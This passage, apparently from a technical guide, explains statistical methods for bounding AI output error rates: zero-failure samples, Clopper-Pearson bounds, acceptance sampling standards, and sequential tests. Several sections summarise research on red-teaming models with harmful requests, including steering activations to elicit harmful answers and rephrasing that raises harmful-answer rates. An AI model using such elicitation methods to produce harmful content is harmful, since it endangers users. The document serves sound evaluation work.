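Small risks also add up when one decision depends on many outputs. *Calidad, Productividad y Competitividad* gives the example of a car boot with 70 welded seams. Even with very good welding, where only one weld in 2,100 fails, about one boot in 30 leaks. A report that draws on 70 extracted figures has the same problem, and the stakes of each figure include the harm a wrong report would do.

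Many small losses can also add up to more than a few large ones. If ordinary errors cost $1,000 each instead of $200, the 98 ordinary errors would cost $98,000 a month, more than the $80,000 from the 2 high-stakes errors. The team should still check high-stakes outputs first, because each of those checks prevents an average loss of $400, compared with $10 for an ordinary check. But most of the loss would then come from outputs that the team has too little time to review, and it could prevent much of that loss only by making the AI system produce fewer errors.

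A few low-stakes checks can help with this if small errors share a cause, as in the earlier example of a faulty prompt. If such a fault puts the wrong price in 500 replies to customers, and each costs $100, the total is $50,000. That is more than a single high-stakes error would cost, yet each reply is far below the $500 threshold. Sixty random checks, costing $300, would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the faulty replies.

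## How many checks bound a rare error rate

Sixty random checks were likely to expose the faulty prompt because it affected 5% of the batch. If all sixty replies had been right, the team could have ruled out a fault that common with 95% confidence. A clean sample sets an *upper bound* on the error rate, and a larger clean sample lowers that bound, but neither proves that the batch has no errors.

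### The zero-failure sample

If a share p of all outputs are wrong, a random sample of n contains no errors with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below p, the team needs a sample so large that it would be clean only 5% of the time if the rate were p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

This is the size of a *zero-failure sample*. The last column shows how long it would take at 500 checks a month, provided the system stays the same:

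| Upper bound on the error rate | Checks needed, all clean | Time at 500 checks a month |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | Less than a month |
| 1% | 299 | Less than a month |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6 months |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 5 years |

For small rates, ln(1 − p) is about −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n is about 3 ÷ p. Rearranging this gives the *rule of three*: if n checks find no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3 ÷ n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand described it for doctors in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a complication rate of zero. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a particular complication can rule out a risk above 3%, but a 3% risk may still be far too high. Eypasch and colleagues give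 the rule for more than 30 patients. At 30, it gives a bound of 10%, and the exact bound is 9.5%.

The factor of 3 depends on the confidence level and rises to 4.6 for 99% confidence. Grossman and Cormack's limit of 0.23% for 1,600 clean documents is higher than 3 ÷ 1,600 = 0.19% because it matches the top of a two-sided 95% interval. That interval leaves only 2.5% above it, so the factor is 3.7.

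"95% confidence" means that the method would give a correct bound in 95% of repeated samples. The probability that the error rate is below a particular bound also depends on what the team believed beforehand, so it need not be 95%. The formula assumes that errors occur independently and that reviewers recognise every error they see. If either assumption fails, the team needs a larger sample.

Many safety tests of AI models are too small for the claims people might base on them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the formula to public sets of harmful requests. A model that gave harmful answers 0.1% of the time would have a 73% chance of passing all 313 requests in StrongREJECT, a widely used set. Even 2,100 clean results, from the largest set reviewed, only bound the rate at 0.14%, or one in 701.

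### Samples that contain errors

In the worked case, 500 uniform checks will almost always find some errors. The *Clopper-Pearson bound* extends the calculation to such samples. If k of n checks find an error, the bound is the rate p at which a sample would contain k or fewer errors exactly 5% of the time:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i outputs from n. With k = 0, only the term (1 − p)ⁿ remains, which gives the zero-failure formula again. A spreadsheet finds the bound as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. For 500 checks, the results are:

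| Errors found in 500 checks | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| 8 | 1.6% | 2.9% |

Finding 5 errors, the average count, doesn't rule out an error rate about twice the one observed. In most months, the count will fall between 2 and 8, so the upper bound on the error rate will vary between 1.3% and 2.9% even though the true rate stays at 1%.

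People often use a simpler method based on the normal distribution, which adds a multiple of the standard error to the observed rate. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this method for large samples, but *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) showed that it works badly for small tests of AI models. If a model gets every question right, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval has no width, so a perfect score on just 20 questions would imply that the model never fails. In the paper's simulations, where the true accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100%, 95% intervals based on 100 questions contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

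Bowyer and colleagues warn against the normal approximation for samples below a few hundred, but it can also be inaccurate in larger samples when errors are rare, because its accuracy depends on the number of errors as well as the number of checks. Five errors in 500 checks give a one-sided normal bound of 1.7%, compared with an exact (Clopper-Pearson) bound of 2.1%. In the worked case, the normal bound falls below the true rate of 1% whenever the sample contains two errors or fewer, which happens in 12% of months. The Clopper-Pearson bound falls below the true rate in 4% of months, which is within the intended 5%.

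Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper-Pearson intervals wider than necessary and recommend two alternatives, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely. This is reasonable advice for estimating a rate, but when a claim is based on a sample with no errors, the exact (Clopper-Pearson) bound is safer than Wilson's. With no errors in 500 checks, the one-sided Wilson bound is 0.54%, but if the true rate were just above that, nearly 7% of samples would still contain no errors. The Bayesian bound is 0.60%, practically the same as the exact one.

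### Batches of limited size

The formulas so far treat the outputs as an endless stream. A month's batch has only 10,000, and each check reduces the number that could still hide an error. If D outputs in a batch of N are wrong, the chance that n different outputs are all right is

C(N − D, n) ÷ C(N, n)

This is the *hypergeometric* probability of finding no errors. The team can rule out D or more errors once it falls to 5%.

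| Errors to rule out in a batch of 10,000 | Checks needed, all clean | Checks needed for the same rate in an endless stream |
|---|---|---|
| 100 or more (1%) | 294 | 299 |
| 10 or more (0.1%) | About 2,590 | 2,995 |
| Even one (0.01%) | 9,500 | 29,956 |

Batch size hardly matters when the sample is a small part of the batch. A batch of a million needs 299 checks to rule out an error rate of 1%, only five more than a batch of 10,000. But to rule out even a single error, the team has to check 95% of the batch, since the one wrong output is equally likely to be anywhere.

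The smaller numbers apply only to claims about this batch. If the team wants to predict next month's error rate, the outputs are a sample from everything the system might produce, and the endless-stream formula applies. Even if reviewers checked all 10,000 outputs and found no errors, the bound on the system's error rate would still be 3 ÷ 10,000, or 0.03%.

### Good systems often fail the test

A team that plans 299 checks to establish a bound of 1% needs a sample with no errors. If its system is wrong 0.5% of the time, the probability of such a sample is only 0.995²⁹⁹, or 22%. For an 80% chance, the true rate p must satisfy (1 − p)²⁹⁹ = 0.8, which gives about 0.075%, or about one-thirteenth of the bound. The same ratio holds for other small bounds.

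An error in the sample therefore prevents the team from making its planned claim, but it doesn't show that the rate is above 1%. Discarding the sample and drawing another 299 would give a system with an error rate of exactly 1% two chances to pass, raising the risk of wrongly clearing it from 5% to almost 10%. A team that expects a few errors should plan a larger sample that allows for them.

### The outputs a bound covers

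A bound applies only to the outputs that had a chance of selection. Suppose a team checks 299 outputs chosen at random from the 2,000 that look hard and finds no errors. It can be confident that fewer than 1% of those 2,000 are wrong, but it would have gotten the same result if all 8,000 easy-looking outputs were wrong.

A bound on the error rate for hard tasks also covers the whole batch if the easy tasks went at least as well. Assuming that they did relies on apparent difficulty being a good guide to errors. This assumption would have failed for o3-mini, which had a high error rate on easy-looking pronoun questions.

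Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a program has no single reliability, because different users give it different inputs. Likewise, a bound from last month's customer emails is weak evidence about the error rate on a new product line whose customers ask about other things.

### Separate bounds for several groups

The number of checks needed depends very little on the size of a large group, so bounding the error rate of each group separately multiplies the total. Ruling out an error rate of 1% or more takes 277 clean checks for the 2,000 hard-looking outputs and 293 for the 8,000 easy-looking ones. Together that is 570, which exceeds the month's budget, whereas 294 would be enough for the batch as a whole. If the batch had ten kinds of task with 1,000 outputs each, bounding every kind at 1% would take 2,580 checks.

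*ANI-Gamut* (2026) is a test of how reliably AI agents work with different network interfaces. To claim that the probability of damage is below 1%, its plan requires a few hundred runs without damage for each combination it reports separately. Pooling the runs would require fewer of them but could hide one bad combination among several good ones.

Each bound also has its own chance of being wrong. If the team calculates ten bounds from independent samples, each with 95% confidence, the chance that all ten are correct may be as low as about 60%.

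Combining separate bounds for each kind of task can greatly overstate the possible error rate for the whole batch. Suppose the team spreads 500 checks evenly over ten kinds of task and finds no errors. Each kind has had 50 checks, so its bound is 5.8%. Combining these bounds implies that up to 5.8% of the batch could be wrong, but the 500 checks taken together give a bound of 0.6%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining figures from the rule of three compounds their pessimism. The rule gives the worst rate compatible with the data, and all ten kinds of task are very unlikely to be at their worst at once.

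For very small groups, sampling saves almost no work. To rule out even one error among the 200 high-stakes outputs, the team would need 190 clean checks, so it might as well check all 200.

### Why testing cannot establish very low rates

Some failures are unacceptable even at rates far below 0.01%. A system that answers a million queries a day and gives a harmful answer to one in a million will give about one harmful answer a day. Bounding the rate at one in a million requires about 3 million checks that find no failure, which would take 500 years at 500 checks a month.

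Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades earlier. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for very low failure rates. Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which would run for about 10 billion hours on average before it failed. Observing one failure would therefore take more than a million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. One failure would be too few for a precise estimate.

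They then asked whether engineers could save time by extrapolating from the bugs they had already fixed. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on an input fell from 98% to 0.08% as engineers found six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement once engineers had removed 23 bugs. But each remaining bug would be harder to find than the last, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Even if tests ran 1,000 times faster than real use, finding the last necessary bug in a slower system that received one input a minute would take 42 years.

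Butler and Finelli add that somebody also has to check whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it. For AI outputs, checking is usually the main obstacle. A model can write a million summaries quickly, but people would need 200,000 hours to check them at 12 minutes each.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that another long run without failures seems to be the only way to become confident that a repair has introduced no new fault. So a team that changes its prompt after finding an error can't simply count clean checks from before the change towards a bound for the new version.

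Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found the basic message of their earlier work still valid, but objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. What testing can establish depends on the system and on how many tests somebody is willing to pay for. Faster computers had made much longer tests possible, so doubt about the program that marks the results had become more important. Similarly, a team that used an AI judge to check 3 million outputs could not rely on the resulting bound of one in a million without knowing how often the judge approves a wrong output.

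### What prior knowledge can add

A team usually knows something about a system before checking its outputs. It may have used earlier versions or know how the supplier tests its models. It can express this knowledge as a prior distribution over the error rate and combine it with the results of the checks.

Littlewood and Strigini first worked out what happens without useful prior knowledge. If a system has run for a time t₀ without failing, an observer who started in a particular state of "complete ignorance" should expect it to run for a further time t without failing with probability

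t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

The chance of surviving another period as long as the first is therefore 50%. If we count outputs instead of hours, 500 checks without an error in a batch of 10,000 give only a 500 ÷ 10,000 = 5% chance that the other 9,500 outputs are all correct.

Prior knowledge improves this figure as extra clean checks would. In a simple version of the model, the observer's prior belief is worth b hours of failure-free running, and t₀ + b replaces t₀ in the formula. For a team with 1,000 clean checks to claim an even chance that the next million outputs will all be right, its prior belief must be worth 999,000 clean checks. The team's own checks then contribute only 0.1% of the evidence, so the claim rests almost entirely on what the team already believed.

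Such a strong belief needs evidence of its own, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that software developers usually had any. A supplier might point out that all n of its previous systems met the requirement. If the observer started with no opinion about the supplier's methods, the probability that the next system will also meet it is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After eight successes, there is still a 10% chance that the next system will fail to meet the requirement. Even this assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and nobody had a convincing way to measure how similar two programs are. Judging how much one language model's record reveals about its successor would be at least as hard.

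Priors can be very useful for more modest error rates. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue that people who have seen no failures should use all the information they have, partly because priors meant to be neutral can lead to conflicting advice. For example, after 500 clean checks, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives an average estimate of 0.2%, while the Jeffreys prior, also a standard choice, gives 0.1%.

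Winkler and colleagues also warn that a deliberately cautious figure can lead to poor decisions when people use it in further calculations. Suppose a review costs $5 and an unnoticed error costs $1,500. If we use the upper bound of 0.6% as the error rate, the expected loss from an unreviewed output is $9, so checking it seems worthwhile. If we use the estimate of 0.2%, the expected loss is only $3, and the check costs more than it saves. An upper bound is suitable for a claim about safety, but a realistic estimate is necessary for decisions about cost.

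### Forecasting from near misses

A sample with no errors can still include outputs that came much closer to failure than others, but an error count doesn't capture this difference. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use it. For each test query, they measured the probability that a model would produce a particular unwanted output, even if it had not done so in the test. They then used the ten highest probabilities to forecast the highest one in a much larger set of queries.

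Researchers have forecast rare failures by converting each query's probability p of producing an unwanted output into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). For many kinds of rare event, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line at the top of the range. The researchers fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it. Suppose one query in 100 has at least a 10⁻⁸ chance of producing the unwanted output, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. On a straight line, the exponent halves with each tenfold increase in queries, so the method forecasts a 10⁻² chance for one query in 10,000 and a 10⁻¹ (10%) chance for one in 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries might therefore produce no failures and still provide evidence of a serious problem.

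In tests with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000. These forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time. They tested sets at most 1,000 times larger than the sample, and always drew both from the same source. They did not examine what happens when users start asking different questions.

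A later test in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) was less encouraging. It applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

Their explanation also shows why the earlier results looked better. When the scores follow a straight line, the usual way of fitting it tends to make forecasts slightly too high. But forecasts can be far too low if the larger set contains a rare kind of query that the sample lacks. In one of their experiments, 0.32% of prompts were optimised attacks. A sample of 44 prompts usually contained none, so a line through its highest scores described only the ordinary prompts, while a set of 891 usually contained at least one attack. No forecasting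 method can avoid this error if the common queries carry little information about the rare ones.

Schwarzer and Niekum instead trained the models to make their worst failures easier to forecast, which reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. Both experiments used small models on artificial tasks, and the training needs a large set of scored examples. Most teams that review AI outputs could not use either method, because they see whether a summary is right but not how close the model came to getting it wrong.

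### Making rare failures more common

Researchers who can modify a model can spend less time waiting for rare errors to appear. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) began *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* by showing how much a single answer per query can miss. They gave five models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

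To estimate how often such rare answers occur with fewer samples, they used *importance sampling*. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. A harmful answer that the alteration made 1,000 times more likely therefore counts as one thousandth of an answer. The weights correct for the alteration, so the estimate is right on average. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It needed only 500 samples to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, whereas a zero-failure sample for that rate needs almost 30,000 clean answers.

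The method requires access to the model's weights and relies on another AI model to recognise harmful answers. Each estimate also applies to only one exact wording. When Angell and colleagues had a model rephrase the requests without trying to make them more effective, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A precise estimate for one query is therefore a poor guide to how often the model will answer harmfully when thousands of users ask for the same thing in their own words.

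### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen

Importance sampling and forecasts from near misses both need a description of the failure in advance. The *Good-Turing* estimate does not, and it estimates the chance that the next output will fail in a way not seen before. It divides the number of kinds of failure that have appeared exactly once by the number of checks, since many one-off failures suggest that other kinds have yet to appear. If 500 checks find 5 errors, and 3 of these are the only examples of their kind, the chance of a new kind of failure in the next output is about 3 ÷ 500 = 0.6%.

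*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper bound on the probability of an unseen kind of failure that holds however often a tester checks the results. The usual bounds hold only for a sample size fixed in advance, or become much looser to allow for repeated checks. On recorded sessions of AI agents, the new bound was substantially tighter than two bounds based on the Good-Turing estimator. The true probability fell slowly as testing continued, from about 0.15 to just under 0.1. The result also depends on how finely failures are divided into kinds, and in this test a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, identified the failures.

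## Accepting or rejecting a batch from a sample

An upper bound describes how bad a batch could be, but a client with 10,000 machine translations also has to decide whether to use them. In *acceptance sampling*, the client checks n outputs chosen at random and accepts the batch if no more than c of them, the *acceptance number*, are wrong. A zero-failure sample uses c = 0 and often rejects good batches. Allowing a few errors in a larger sample makes this much rarer.

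### From telephone parts to an international standard

Acceptance sampling began in the Bell telephone system in the 1920s. In the method Dodge and Romig (1929) described in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, the buyer names a share of defective pieces that would make a lot unsatisfactory and limits the buyer's risk, which is the chance of accepting such a lot. Many combinations of sample size n and allowed number of defective pieces c meet this limit, so Dodge and Romig chose the one that needs the least inspection in the long run. Suppose a factory delivers lots of 1,000 pieces, usually with 1% defective, and the buyer wants at most a 10% chance of accepting a lot with 5% defective. The best plan is to inspect 130 pieces and accept the lot if no more than three are defective.

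The method spread when the US military had to check wartime supplies. According to *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982), Bell staff were heavily involved in the early plans. These developed into the standard MIL-STD-105, whose last version was the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989). Its plans cover data, records and administrative procedures as well as goods, so applying them to AI outputs would be a modest extension.

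The department cancelled the standard in 1995, but two close descendants are still in use. One is ANSI/ASQ Z1.4, which Vandenbemden (2026), in *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, names as the active American standard. The other is the new international standard, ISO 2859-1, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (ISO, 2026). Vandenbemden expects a revision of Z1.4 to follow it.

### The two risks of a wrong decision

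Two error rates and two risks describe what a plan should achieve. The *acceptable quality limit* (AQL) is the highest error rate at which batches should usually pass. *Rejectable quality* is a higher error rate at which they should rarely pass. The *producer's risk* is the chance of rejecting a batch whose error rate equals the AQL, and the *consumer's risk* is the chance of accepting a batch of rejectable quality. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* gives 1% to 20% as the typical range for each risk.

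The *operating characteristic curve* of a plan plots the chance of accepting a batch against its true error rate. This table gives points on the curves of four plans:

| True error rate | 299 checks, no errors allowed | 473 checks, up to 1 | 628 checks, up to 2 | 500 checks, up to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% | 97% | 99.8% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 76% | 87% | 98% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 32% | 39% | 76% |
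| 1% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 26% |
| 2% | 0.2% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% | 1% |

Suppose the AQL is 0.1% and rejectable quality is 1%. The plans with 299, 473 and 628 checks all have a consumer's risk of about 5%, but their producer's risks are 26%, 8% and 3%. A larger sample with a higher acceptance number distinguishes good batches from bad ones more reliably.

The plan with 500 checks comes from a US government inspection rule, reproduced by CustomsMobile, that lists it under an AQL of 0.25%. Accepted batches can have a higher error rate than this. A batch with 0.5% errors would pass 76% of the time, and one with 1% errors would pass 26% of the time. The Department of Defense warns that the AQL alone does not determine the chance of accepting an individual batch. The AQL describes what should happen on average over a long series of batches. A client who receives a single batch should choose a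 plan by its consumer's risk rather than its AQL.

### What each plan costs

At 12 minutes each, 299 checks take about 60 hours and 628 take about 126. The worked case has only 100 hours available, so the team could use the plan with 473 checks or spread the 628 checks over a longer period.

The smaller sample may cost more in the end, depending on what happens to rejected batches. If reviewers check every remaining output in them, the average number of checks per batch is

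n + (1 − P) × (N − n)

where N is the batch size and P is the chance of acceptance. For a batch of 10,000 with 0.1% errors, this comes to about 2,800 checks with the 299-check plan and 870 with the 628-check plan. The smaller sample saves 329 checks at first but sends a good batch to full review about one time in four.

*Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) shows the same pattern for lots of 1,000 pieces. A sample of 75 with no defects allowed led to an average of 340 inspections per lot, while a sample of 170 with up to two defects allowed led to 205. Samples larger than 170 raised the average again, because full inspections were already rare.

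Full review of rejected batches also limits the errors that remain. If reviewers correct every error they find, the average error rate after review is P × p × (N − n) ÷ N, where p is the rate before review. This average rises with p at first, then falls as the team rejects and corrects more batches. It never exceeds about 0.12% with the 299-check plan or 0.20% with the 628-check plan. The 299-check plan is stricter and leaves fewer errors because it triggers more full reviews.

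In the worked case, the system's error rate is 1%, so each of the three stricter plans would reject its output in about 19 months out of 20. Reviewing the 9,701 outputs that remain after 299 checks would take 1,940 hours. A team with 100 hours a month can use such a plan only if it can respond to a rejection without reviewing all the remaining outputs.

### Stopping early

A *sequential test* lets reviewers stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. They check outputs one at a time in random order, and after each check they accept the batch, reject it or continue.

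The statistician Abraham Wald developed the classic version, which uses a running score, during the Second World War. With an AQL of 0.1% and rejectable quality of 1%, an error is ten times as likely in the bad batch as in the good one, so each error adds ln(0.01 ÷ 0.001) = 2.30 to the score. A correct output is slightly more likely in the good batch, so each one changes the score by ln(0.99 ÷ 0.999) = −0.009. To keep both risks at about 5%, the team accepts the batch when the score falls to ln(0.05 ÷ 0.95) = −2.94 and rejects it when the score reaches +2.94.

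The team accepts the batch after 326 checks with no errors or 581 with one error. It rejects the batch if a second error appears within the first 185 checks or a third within the first 440. The risks are close to those of the 628-check plan, but the test needs about 410 checks on average for a batch with 0.1% errors and 250 for one with 1%.

According to ISO's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* (2017), sequential sampling needs up to 85% fewer checks than a single sample when batches are very good. Double sampling, which allows one additional sample when the first is inconclusive, needs at most 37% fewer. However, reviewers can't know in advance how long a sequential test will take. In the example, a batch with 0.1% errors would still be undecided after 500 checks about a quarter of the time. The ISO plans therefore limit the number of checks and include a rule for deciding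 the batch when reviewers reach that limit. The risk calculations take the limit into account.

The team must choose the stopping rule before it starts checking. Suppose it plans 299 checks with no errors allowed, finds one error and decides to switch to the plan with 473 checks and one error allowed. Each plan has a 5% chance of accepting a batch with 1% errors, but switching this way raises the chance to 7.6%. For this reason, ISO forbids changing from one type of plan to another during inspection.

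BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* also permits sequential plans for an isolated batch if the batch is large and its expected error rate is well below 10%. The standard assumes that errors occur independently, which may not be true of AI outputs from the same prompt.

### Random within the batch, risk-based between batches

Quality control uses both random sampling and attention to risk, but for different decisions. Within a batch, MIL-STD-105E requires inspectors to select units at random "without regard to their quality". If a batch has recognisable parts, inspectors may sample each part in proportion to its size, but must still select at random within it. An inspector who picked the units that looked worst could not use the plan's operating characteristic curve.

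The amount of inspection depends on the supplier's record. The Department of Defense gives these *switching rules*:

| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened inspection | Two rejected batches out of five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | Five accepted batches in a row |
| Normal to reduced | Ten accepted batches in a row, few defects in their samples, steady production, and a decision that less inspection is desirable |
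| Reduced to normal | One rejected batch, irregular production or another reason for concern |
| Stop accepting by sample | Five rejected batches in total during tightened inspection |

Once inspectors have stopped, they may resume only after the supplier has taken corrective action, and they start with tightened inspection. In the worked case, with monthly batches and any plan that rejects batches with a 1% error rate 95% of the time, inspection would stop after about seven months. The rules would then require a repair to the system, and more sampling could not substitute for it.

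The choice of plan affects whether a good system qualifies for less inspection. A system with a 0.1% error rate has about a 77% chance of ten acceptances in a row under the 628-check plan, but only a 5% chance under the 299-check plan. Two rejections in five consecutive batches are enough to trigger tightened inspection, and the 299-check plan would reject at least two in any given five about 38% of the time, even though the system meets its target.

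*Skip-lot* plans leave some batches unchecked. The 2026 edition of ISO 2859-1 adds a procedure for this and sets requirements for both the producer and the product. Inspectors choose at random which batches to skip, so a supplier can't prepare for the inspections. US government inspectors of military rations use a similar scheme, described in DLA's *Procedures for Alternative Skip-Lot End-Item Inspection Requirements for Government End-Item Verification Inspections* (2020). They rely mainly on the contractor's own inspection results and keep government checks to a minimum. *Confidence-Based Skip-Lot Sampling* (Boarnet and Powell, 2025) proposes a Bayesian version for ammunition that continues to estimate the quality of each batch even when inspectors skip some.

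All these rules use evidence from earlier random samples to decide how much to inspect. Difficulty-targeted review uses an impression of the task instead.

### Separate limits for serious and minor errors

A batch with three misspelled greetings should not count the same as one with three wrong doses. MIL-STD-105E sorts defects into three classes:

- A *critical* defect is likely to make the product unsafe for people who use or depend on it, or to stop a major item such as an aircraft from doing its job.
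- A *major* defect is likely to cause a failure or make the product much less usable.
- A *minor* defect has little effect on use.

Each class can have its own AQL, and the switching rules apply to each class separately. A team could therefore apply several limits to one sample of 500 outputs, for example allowing up to three major errors but no critical ones. These classes describe severity, not stakes, so they affect whether the batch is accepted but not which outputs are sampled.

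An acceptance number of 0 can make a plan look safer than it is. If 500 checks find no critical errors, the upper bound on the critical error rate is still 0.6%, or 60 outputs in the batch. MIL-STD-105E has no AQL below 0.01%, and Dodge and Romig said in 1941 that sampling may be unsuitable for characteristics of vital importance if inspectors can check every piece. In the worked case, reviewers can check all 200 high-stakes outputs, and Deming's rule, which compares costs, also favors doing so.

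### What clinical trials missed with fewer checks

Medicine has moved from exhaustive to risk-based checks under regulation. Companies that run clinical trials send monitors to hospitals to compare the trial data with patients' original records, which is called *source data verification*. Many used to have monitors compare every value, although the 1996 guideline on good clinical practice, ICH E6, already allowed statistical sampling. The International Council for Harmonisation adopted the current version, ICH E6(R3), in January 2025. Under this version, sponsors should match monitoring to the risks of the trial. Monitors may verify samples of the data and adjust the sample size in response to earlier findings, much as factory inspectors do under switching rules.

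In *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials*, Sheetz and colleagues (2014) analysed 1,168 trials and found that exhaustive verification led to corrections in about 1.1% of the data. That figure doesn't show how many of the corrections mattered, and a rare correction may concern a patient's safety.

In *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials*, Stenning and colleagues (2018) tested whether warning signs can direct monitors to the right hospitals. In three cancer trials, they used centrally held data to identify hospitals that seemed to need a visit, then matched each with a similar hospital that did not. Monitors found at least one major or critical problem that central checks had missed in 37 of 42 visits (88%) to the flagged hospitals and 34 of 42 visits (81%) to the others. Many of the problems concerned patients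 who should have renewed their consent. Excluding these, the figures were 86% and 60%, so the warning signs had some value. But a sponsor that visited only the flagged hospitals would have missed serious problems at more than half of the others.

### What counts as a batch of AI outputs

Factory standards require the items in a batch to have a common origin. MIL-STD-105E calls for units of one type, made under essentially the same conditions at about the same time, and ISO applies its rules separately to each producer and production process. For an AI system, the equivalent is probably a batch of outputs from one model, given one prompt and one kind of task.

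People who write about software have begun to suggest such batches for code written by AI agents. *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output*, a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, proposes grouping changes by workflow, such as a week's updates to the software packages a program depends on. The post warns that mixing workflows "destroys the statistics". Each kind of output would have its own AQL, perhaps 4% for cosmetic problems in documentation and 0.1% for wrong refund decisions.

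A uniform sample from a mixed batch still represents the mixture as a whole, but one decision then covers outputs of very different quality. Suppose 500 outputs of a new kind have a 10% error rate and the other 9,500 are all correct. The batch contains 50 errors, a rate of 0.5%, so the 628-check plan would accept it 39% of the time, although the new kind of output should clearly fail. With separate batches, the team would detect the problem easily, but it would need a sample for each batch.

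Under the proposal, a batch of 3,200 gets 125 checks, in line with the factory tables. Even if no errors are allowed in the sample, a batch with a 1% error rate would pass about 28% of the time. A company with a target error rate of 0.1% for refund decisions might find that risk unacceptable.

### Whether a good record survives a model update

Switching rules allow reduced inspection after a record of good results, but only while the process that produced those results continues. A factory that replaced its machines and materials could not sensibly stay on reduced inspection, and a new model or a substantially changed prompt is a comparable change. The cautious approach is to return to normal inspection after every such change, though old results may still be useful as prior knowledge.

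This makes reduced inspection hard to qualify for. A team with monthly batches needs most of a year to get ten accepted, and it may change its model several times in that period. Weekly batches would shorten the wait to ten weeks. But a weekly batch of 2,500 needs almost as large a sample as a monthly batch of 10,000 to keep the same risks, so the team would need nearly four times as many checks each month. Where models change often, most teams will probably remain on normal inspection, and skip-lot plans will suit only stable, high-volume work.

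### What to do with a rejected batch

When a factory rejects a batch, somebody usually inspects all of it. *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output* recommends the same for code, along with an audit of the workflow's recently accepted changes. For administrative records, *Attribute Sampling Plans* says that an organisation may inspect everything from the failed period and redo the work. Inspecting everything is feasible for 40 code changes but not for the thousands of outputs in the worked case.

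With an AI system, the team can also produce the whole batch again, often for much less than the cost of reviewing it, but it should find and correct the cause of the errors first. If it only reruns a system with a 1% error rate and samples each new batch with a plan that has a 5% consumer's risk, it has about a 40% chance of accepting at least one of the first ten batches, even if none is better than the one it rejected. Factory standards have rules against similar shortcuts. Under MIL-STD-105E, inspectors don't count resubmitted batches when deciding whether to tighten inspection. *MIL-STD-1916*, a later military standard, requires the supplier to correct the cause of the defects before inspection returns from tightened to normal.

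If the team can't find the cause, it can put the batch to a use where errors matter less, such as internal drafts, or have people do the work instead. If the errors seem confined to one kind of task, the team can reject only that part of the batch. It should first confirm the pattern with a new sample, since a few errors can seem to form a pattern by chance.

Acceptance sampling also requires holding the outputs until the batch is accepted or rejected. A company can delay a batch of translations for a week, but replies to customers usually go out at once. Rejecting a month's replies after customers have read them can only lead to corrections and a change to the system. A sequential test that runs throughout the month is then more useful than a single decision at the end, because the company can stop the system as soon as the test's score reaches the rejection limit.

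## Combining targeted and uniform checks in one design

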